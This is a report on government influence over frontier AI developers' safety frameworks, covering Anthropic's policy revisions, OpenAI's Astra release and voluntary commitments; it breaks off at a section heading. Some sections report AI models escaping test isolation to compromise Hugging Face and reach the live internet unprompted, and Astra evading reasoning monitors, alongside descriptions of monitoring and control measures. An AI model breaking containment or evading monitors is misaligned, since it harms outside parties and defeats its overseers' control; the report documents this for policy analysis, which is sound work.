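# Government influence over frontier AI companies' safety policies

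## Frontier AI companies, their safety frameworks and the governments they deal with

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and until recently they wrote nearly all of the safety rules for that work themselves. Governments have tried to shape, enforce or override those rules by collecting promises, passing laws, writing contracts, restricting exports and making threats. A government's act counts as influence only if the company's safety policy would have been different without it. This is often hard to establish, since the company may have wanted the same policy anyway.

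A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI also train large models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind. Membership of the group is not fixed, because new releases keep raising the highest level of capability and a company that doesn't improve its models can drop out.

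Most of the Western companies publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. METR, a research organisation that proposed the idea in 2023, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its list includes firms that few people would place at the frontier, such as Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada, but no Chinese company. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with nominees from more than 30 countries, found that most such risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework and comply with it.

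### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is a useful example because Anthropic published the first such framework, and other companies and legislators have borrowed from it. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Other documents cover ordinary misuse.

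A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's policy has four:

- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon of this kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
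- People rely so heavily on AI systems, and give them so much access, that a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its makers did not intend) could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

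In the last of these, doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit of it, the yearly gain is ninefold. Two such years in one would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI does have one, and that threshold determined the outcome of the case described below.

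Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the test results, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The policy also requires an extra analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model. A markedly riskier model used only inside the company requires one too, within 30 days.

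Anthropic lists its safeguards in two columns. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of its rivals. For the first weapons threshold, that means classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter at the higher thresholds. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations by itself, because if a careful company paused, careless ones might take the lead.

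The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. The officer is a staff member who also interprets the policy in doubtful cases. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when the company has removed important material from the published report on a model past the automated-research threshold.

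The same two officers propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust; regulators have no vote. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The policy has had nine versions in under three years, based on the count in Anthropic (2026) plus the July text.

Other frameworks follow this structure to varying degrees. All twelve companies in METR's comparison described safeguards for release and some form of accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds, and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic and OpenAI also cover legal compliance in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to match its practices to Californian and European requirements, but kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A company that breaches its voluntary framework may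 therefore not have breached its legal one, and vice versa.

### From a threshold to a release: the Astra case

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each risk. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

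On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, the company announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and that it would ask government agencies and outside organisations to test the model. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

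A separate accident was slowing OpenAI down at the same time. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and the company paused some frontier training for two weeks. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, by which it was judging Astra, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the company's systems.

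OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the further tests that settled the question of capability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

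Under its framework, the company then had to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In a test of attempts to trick the models into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with safeguards switched off, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the result.

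OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. All the figures are the company's own, and they are open to argument. A refusal rate of 91.5% lets roughly one attempt in twelve past the model itself, leaving the classifiers and monitors behind it to catch the rest. OpenAI also admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade monitors of its written reasoning when testers told it to try. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether these safeguards are "sufficient". Still, the threshold delayed a flagship product and stopped work that the company would otherwise have continued. This was not the first time that uncertainty alone had led a company to take precautions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened protections on new models because they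 could not rule out help with biological weapons.

### The government bodies and their powers

Seven bodies, or kinds of body, recur in dealings with frontier developers. They differ most in what they can compel.

| Body | What it can order | What it cannot order |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department | Nothing. It tests companies' private models by agreement | Access to a model, a delay or a change |
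| National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency | Security requirements for classified government systems | That a private company submit a model or hold it back |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export bureau | A licence before a company exports a product or gives foreigners access to it, if need be by private letter to that company | A new safety framework, or limits on purely domestic use by Americans |
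| The Pentagon | The terms of its own contracts, and the exclusion of a supplier from defence systems as a supply chain risk | The terms on which a company serves civilian customers |
| State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states | Documents, by subpoena. For penalties or a ban they must go to court | Approval of a model before release |
| European AI Office, part of the European Commission | Information, access for evaluation and corrective measures, backed by Commission fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Anything about a model kept off the EU market |
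| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing. It also tests by agreement | Access to a model, a delay or a change |

The president, who sits above the American agencies, can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies serve national defence needs. Joe Biden used it to require disclosures from AI companies. Donald Trump had not invoked it by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, and his administration described his 2 June executive order on AI and cybersecurity as voluntary. However, formal powers are a poor guide to what officials can obtain. That summer, OpenAI negotiated with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, and the White House then maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

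CAISI has little legal force, but it matters because it is the US government's main centre for finding out what the models can do. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new body as "pro-innovation". Its mandate shifted towards national security and foreign AI. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended a long list of tasks for it but did not make them binding.

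CAISI has an operating budget of about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. This consists of a $10 million appropriation for 2026 and CAISI's share of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that even a bare-bones centre would need $26 million a year. It puts the figure for a fully equipped one at $84 million, of which about $52 million would pay for the four main lines of work and the rest for computing, contractors and other staff. For 2027 the administration asked for $27 million according to IFP, or $28 million according to *Budget Updates and Discussion* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page.

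IFP is arguing for a bigger CAISI, and its model is rough. It prices every employee at the same senior government salary, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of top researchers. Still, its conclusion that CAISI should grow is hard to dispute. If the US spent the same share of its budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its own institute, CAISI would get $850 million a year. CAISI's standing inside the government is also uncertain. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test findings. In the same letter (*CAISI Letter*, 2026), he points out that the 2 June order gave tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

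### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework.
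- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes version 2 of its framework.
- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- July 2025: the Trump administration releases its AI Action Plan.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its policy.
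- Early 2026: the Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the executive order on AI and cybersecurity.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic.
- July 2026: OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during a test.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces that Astra may be a Critical model.
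- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases Astra.
- 29 September 2026: AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 3 December 2026: the White House announces deadlines of 31 December for internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies, and of 31 January 2027 for minimum control standards, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

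## What it means for a company to set its own safety rules

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it applied a rule that it had written to test results that it had largely produced, and it had already announced that it would rewrite the rule. No official had a formal vote at any of these steps. Control isn't always so complete. A company can lose its hold on one step and keep the others, so it helps to divide the freedom to set safety rules into five powers:

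- Writing the rule. The company chooses which dangers to cover, where the thresholds lie and what happens when a model crosses one. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, whereas Google's also covered manipulation, automated research and misaligned models.
- Interpreting it. Someone has to decide what the rule means in a doubtful case. Suppose AI tools speed up research dramatically, but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. Does that count as the "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's automated-research threshold? In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it does not.
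- Judging compliance. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its main procedures. Its own officers judge whether a model is safe enough.
- Amending it. Anthropic has used this power eight times since 2023.
- Punishing a breach. Anthropic promises to investigate reports from staff and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but its policy sets no penalty.

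A company that holds all five powers must still obey laws on fraud, product safety and exports, whatever its framework says. Even a law about frameworks can leave a company with some of these powers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets each developer choose where to set them. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, leaves them slightly less freedom in writing their frameworks. It calls for measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model in question has not reached.

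### Legal and practical freedom

A company is legally free to do something if no court or agency can stop or punish it. It is practically free to do it only if it can bear the consequences. A company can have a lot of either kind of freedom and little of the other.

Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own rule but faces a fine for breaking it. California's SB 53 is the main American example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The company keeps the powers to write and amend the framework. It loses the power to punish and has to share the powers to interpret and judge, since a court may read the framework differently. It's still fair to say that the company sets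 the rule, because a court can enforce only what the company wrote. But the fine gives the company a reason to commit to less, since a promise to consider a pause is much harder to break than a promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps. Most of those frameworks were older than the California law, so the threat of a fine can't be the main cause of the vagueness.

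Suppose an official asks a company to hold back a model for more tests. The official has no legal authority to insist, but the company expects to lose its release date if it refuses, perhaps because it needs a licence or a contract from the same government. The company formally holds all five powers, but it controls the release only if it can withstand the consequences of refusing. OpenAI's talks with the government before the wide release of GPT-5.6 came close to this case. A company in this position may have less room to refuse than one that faces a fine. It could weigh a fine of $1 million against the cost of complying, but the consequences of refusing an informal request are not fixed and have no obvious limit.

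Competition also limits a company's practical freedom to set its own safety rules, because a delay hurts it more when a rival is about to launch. That pressure may be as strong as pressure from a government, but it is not government influence.

### How to tell whether a government changed a policy

Nobody can observe what a company's policy would have been without a government's act, so the evidence for influence is always indirect. A company's stated reasons are some evidence, though the company has an interest in how they sound. Timing can rule out a cause. For example, a lawsuit filed in November doesn't explain a rule adopted in August unless the company expected the lawsuit. The text of a policy can also be evidence if it borrows a law's vocabulary or covers matters the company had previously left out.

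OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document of May 2026, is a fairly clear case of laws shaping a company's written safety rules. The company's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's announcement, the compliance document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines "systemic" risk by combining the definitions in Californian and European law. OpenAI would probably not have written this without those two laws. It is less certain whether they also changed its conduct, because OpenAI presents the document as an explanation of how its existing practices fit the requirements.

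The counterfactual test sometimes gives odd results. If competition and a government demand would each have produced the same change, removing either one leaves the policy as it is, so the test implies that neither mattered. In such cases it is better to ask whether the government's act would have been enough by itself. The definition also requires an act, so government inaction doesn't count as influence even when it helps explain a company's decision. For example, a company may drop a costly safeguard because no law obliges its rivals to adopt it.

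### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, mainly addressed the risk that people with limited resources would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

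The next three versions kept the promise but changed how Anthropic would carry it out. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter schedule had made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. It turned the threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint" that leads to further study instead of automatically triggering safeguards. But it also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

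The change of May 2025 is more open to suspicion. Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in the same month, and the timing suggests that the need to comply prompted the change. Anthropic gave technical reasons for all these revisions, and none of those reasons involved a government.

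Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised that, whatever other companies did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that promise, the commitment to pause that followed from it, and the fixed lists of safeguards for future models.

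Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Second, the company had hoped that governments would help by the time models neared the hardest thresholds, but Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

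Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. An executive put the competitive argument more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but those promises depend on what competitors do. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the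 situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, the company says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

Some people had understood the old policy as binding. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had said it was more than a dozen times and had invited the commenter to hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with arguments that it finds reasonable, but credits the company with openly withdrawing the promise before breaking it. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which it stops and others race ahead, had not yet arisen, so it apparently gave up the pause clause before the clause had ever stopped a training run.

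Competition is the best-supported cause of the rewrite, followed by government inaction, since a federal law binding every developer might have led Anthropic to keep the clause. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order was government action rather than inaction. It is part of the political climate that Anthropic complains about, though the company doesn't single it out. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a deadline that month in a dispute over military use of Claude, but Anthropic doesn't mention the dispute among its reasons, and other documents govern what customers may do with its models.

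### OpenAI's and Google's revisions

OpenAI has made fewer formal changes. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from Low to Critical and covered persuasion as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Version 2, published in April 2025, kept only the High and Critical levels and dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. It also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

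OpenAI's reasoning resembles Anthropic's: if a dangerous capability is already on the market, one company's restraint protects fewer people. But every company can reason this way. One relaxes a safeguard because a rival's model is already out, and the next does so because two such models are out. Total risk can then rise substantially even if no company makes a large change. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across companies in this way. OpenAI's conditions slow the process, but OpenAI also judges whether it has met them.

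Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had reached version 3.0 by December 2025. The revisions have mostly lengthened the list of dangers it covers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, but also asks the company to reverse its "backsliding" on commitments to pause.

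The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Over the same period, as American and European compliance deadlines approached, these companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. Companies plausibly expanded these documents because of governments but weakened the central pledge to pause because of competition. Since pledges weakened across the industry, a demand on any single company is unlikely to explain the change.

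### Pressure from rivals, investors and staff

Rivals can also push standards up. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safeguards, and it says this partly worked. OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google followed five months after that. Some companies also adopted classifiers against biological misuse similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework predates the international summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to write one, so that promise can't have caused it. It is much harder to tell whether companies that published after Seoul were imitating rivals or keeping their promise to governments.

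Anthropic's current policy contains a small version of the same mechanism. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to do so, though not to delay a model in the meantime.

There is less public evidence of influence from investors. Anthropic doesn't mention them among its reasons for version 3.0, and its policy gives them no direct part in amendments. Their pressure is probably hard to separate from that of rivals, since a delay that lets a competitor take customers also lowers the return on investment. Anthropic admits that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is about as close as its policy comes to discussing investor pressure. Investors may still have influenced the policy, but the published record can't establish that they caused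 any particular revision.

Staff matter as a check on a company mainly because they know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and can send reports about the officer in charge of the policy to a board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising an employer, to suppress safety concerns. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive its Risk Reports unredacted. Anthropic now guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because it considers some of the material too sensitive for a growing company to circulate. Staff have less protection at Meta, which the Future of Life Institute criticises for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

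### How outside assessors scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores aren't surprising when the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so the researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical framework that matched the best company on each criterion. That framework would score 54%, three times the median, using only commitments that some company had already made.

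| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without any new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, against 75% for Anthropic. Seven companies also scored zero on internal audit. Every framework scored below 25% on the most basic question, which is how much risk the company is willing to accept. If a company says it will keep risk "acceptable" without defining the term, no outsider can establish that it has failed.

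The scores rate companies' written policies and don't measure how well companies follow them. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before the 2026 rewrite.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. On those four, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI received a D, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D−, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral an F. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. Still, its criticisms overlap heavily with those of Stelling and colleagues: thresholds that nobody can measure, few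 independent audits and unclear authority to stop a release. The institute also wants OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's new rules

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards reduced so that the tests would measure their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

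OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided task by task what could safely resume. The two-week training pause in the summer covered reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and, separately, to evidence that Astra might be a Critical model.

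The break-in had exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the warning about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of that model with tools.

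OpenAI wrote these rules, which went beyond its Preparedness Framework, and put them into force before revising the framework. Setting its own rules let OpenAI act quickly, since a legislature could hardly have produced rules for network isolation in a few weeks. But OpenAI could have loosened its rules just as quickly.

The new defences soon failed in part. On 20 September a research model doing a search exercise with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) that the model could not reach the live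 internet. The safety case also relied on monitors to catch any attempt that succeeded, and they caught this one.

The pause lasted until 1 October. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for the whole field. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its stated long-term aim was safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

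On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller set of rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train in isolated environments without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of them. OpenAI did not claim that this isolation was unbreakable. If a research model does reach the internet, the work pauses automatically. Staff can also halt a job through a central control system, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. Output from frontier research models also stops if the control system itself becomes unavailable.

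OpenAI has also begun to share the power to judge its models' safety. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site, under agreed procedures for disputes and publication. This gives outsiders much better access than a published framework does, but they have it because OpenAI invited them.

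The accident explains most of these changes. The new rules address the failures of July and September, and OpenAI had paused training and expanded its monitoring well before California sued it over escaped agents in mid-November. The lawsuit may have affected the timing or wording of the November announcement. The European investigations that the press expected by December came later still. Existing laws could also have influenced OpenAI, which already faced Californian and European requirements when the break-in happened. There is no good way to measure that effect without a similar accident at a company not subject to such laws.

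OpenAI now wants its competitors to accept comparable limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposes a series of capability limits, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

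The proposal relies on the same argument about rivals that Anthropic used to withdraw its pause commitment. But OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, and it released Astra between the two pauses. A leading company can evidently withstand pausing alone for a week or two. A pause of several months would be a much stronger test of the argument, and no frontier developer has tried one.

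## Voluntary commitments to governments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own. A company that fears falling behind if it alone holds back can make the same commitment as its rivals at the same time, and frontier developers have done this repeatedly since 2023. Unlike a company's own safety framework, a commitment has a recipient who can complain if the company drops it. But the government usually can't sue over a broken commitment as it could over a contract, in which each side gives something and a court can enforce the exchange. Unlike a law, a commitment also doesn't cover companies that choose not to make it.

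| Commitment | Who promised | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later sixteen | Nobody has the job | Bad publicity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Mostly outside researchers, who read what the companies publish | Bad publicity |
| Testing agreements with CAISI, 2024 and 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, then reportedly Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI, by testing the models | No known penalty |
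| Framework under the order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Officials from several agencies | No penalty, but perhaps lost contracts or privileges |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | Nothing specified |

### What could make a promise bind

Reputation is the most obvious reason for a company to keep a voluntary commitment, but it works only if outsiders can see a breach and the company cares what they think. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, some people who had relied on it were angry, but Anthropic had presumably expected this and dropped the promise anyway.

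American laws against deceptive business practices can also give a promise some legal force. If a company says publicly that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and it doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general can argue that it has misled its customers. But the statement has to matter to customers and be specific enough to be false. A general promise to advance safety research would be very hard to prove false.

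Promises can also affect lawsuits over accidents. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company met the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonable company would have taken. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become that standard. A company that skipped a test all its rivals ran would then have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care, even if it had never promised to run the test.

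Finally, lawmakers can make a voluntary commitment legally binding. California did something close to this in September 2025, when SB 53 required large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that sixteen companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024. The prospect of such a law may also give companies a reason to keep their promises, but that claim needs to be checked more closely against the record.

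### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration:

- to have their own staff and outsiders attack models in search of dangers ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons and cyberattacks
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it
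- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests
- to study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to use AI on major social problems, such as detecting cancer early.

These promises at first covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so they did not apply to GPT-4. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's best model. Under the original wording, a company far behind the leaders would have promised almost nothing. Apple joined in July 2024.

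The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order of October 2023 put requirements on developers, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts. Nobody withdrew the voluntary promises, so they outlasted the compulsory rules. This is weak evidence of the companies' commitment, because a promise is easy to leave in place when nobody checks whether it is kept.

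### Did the companies keep them?

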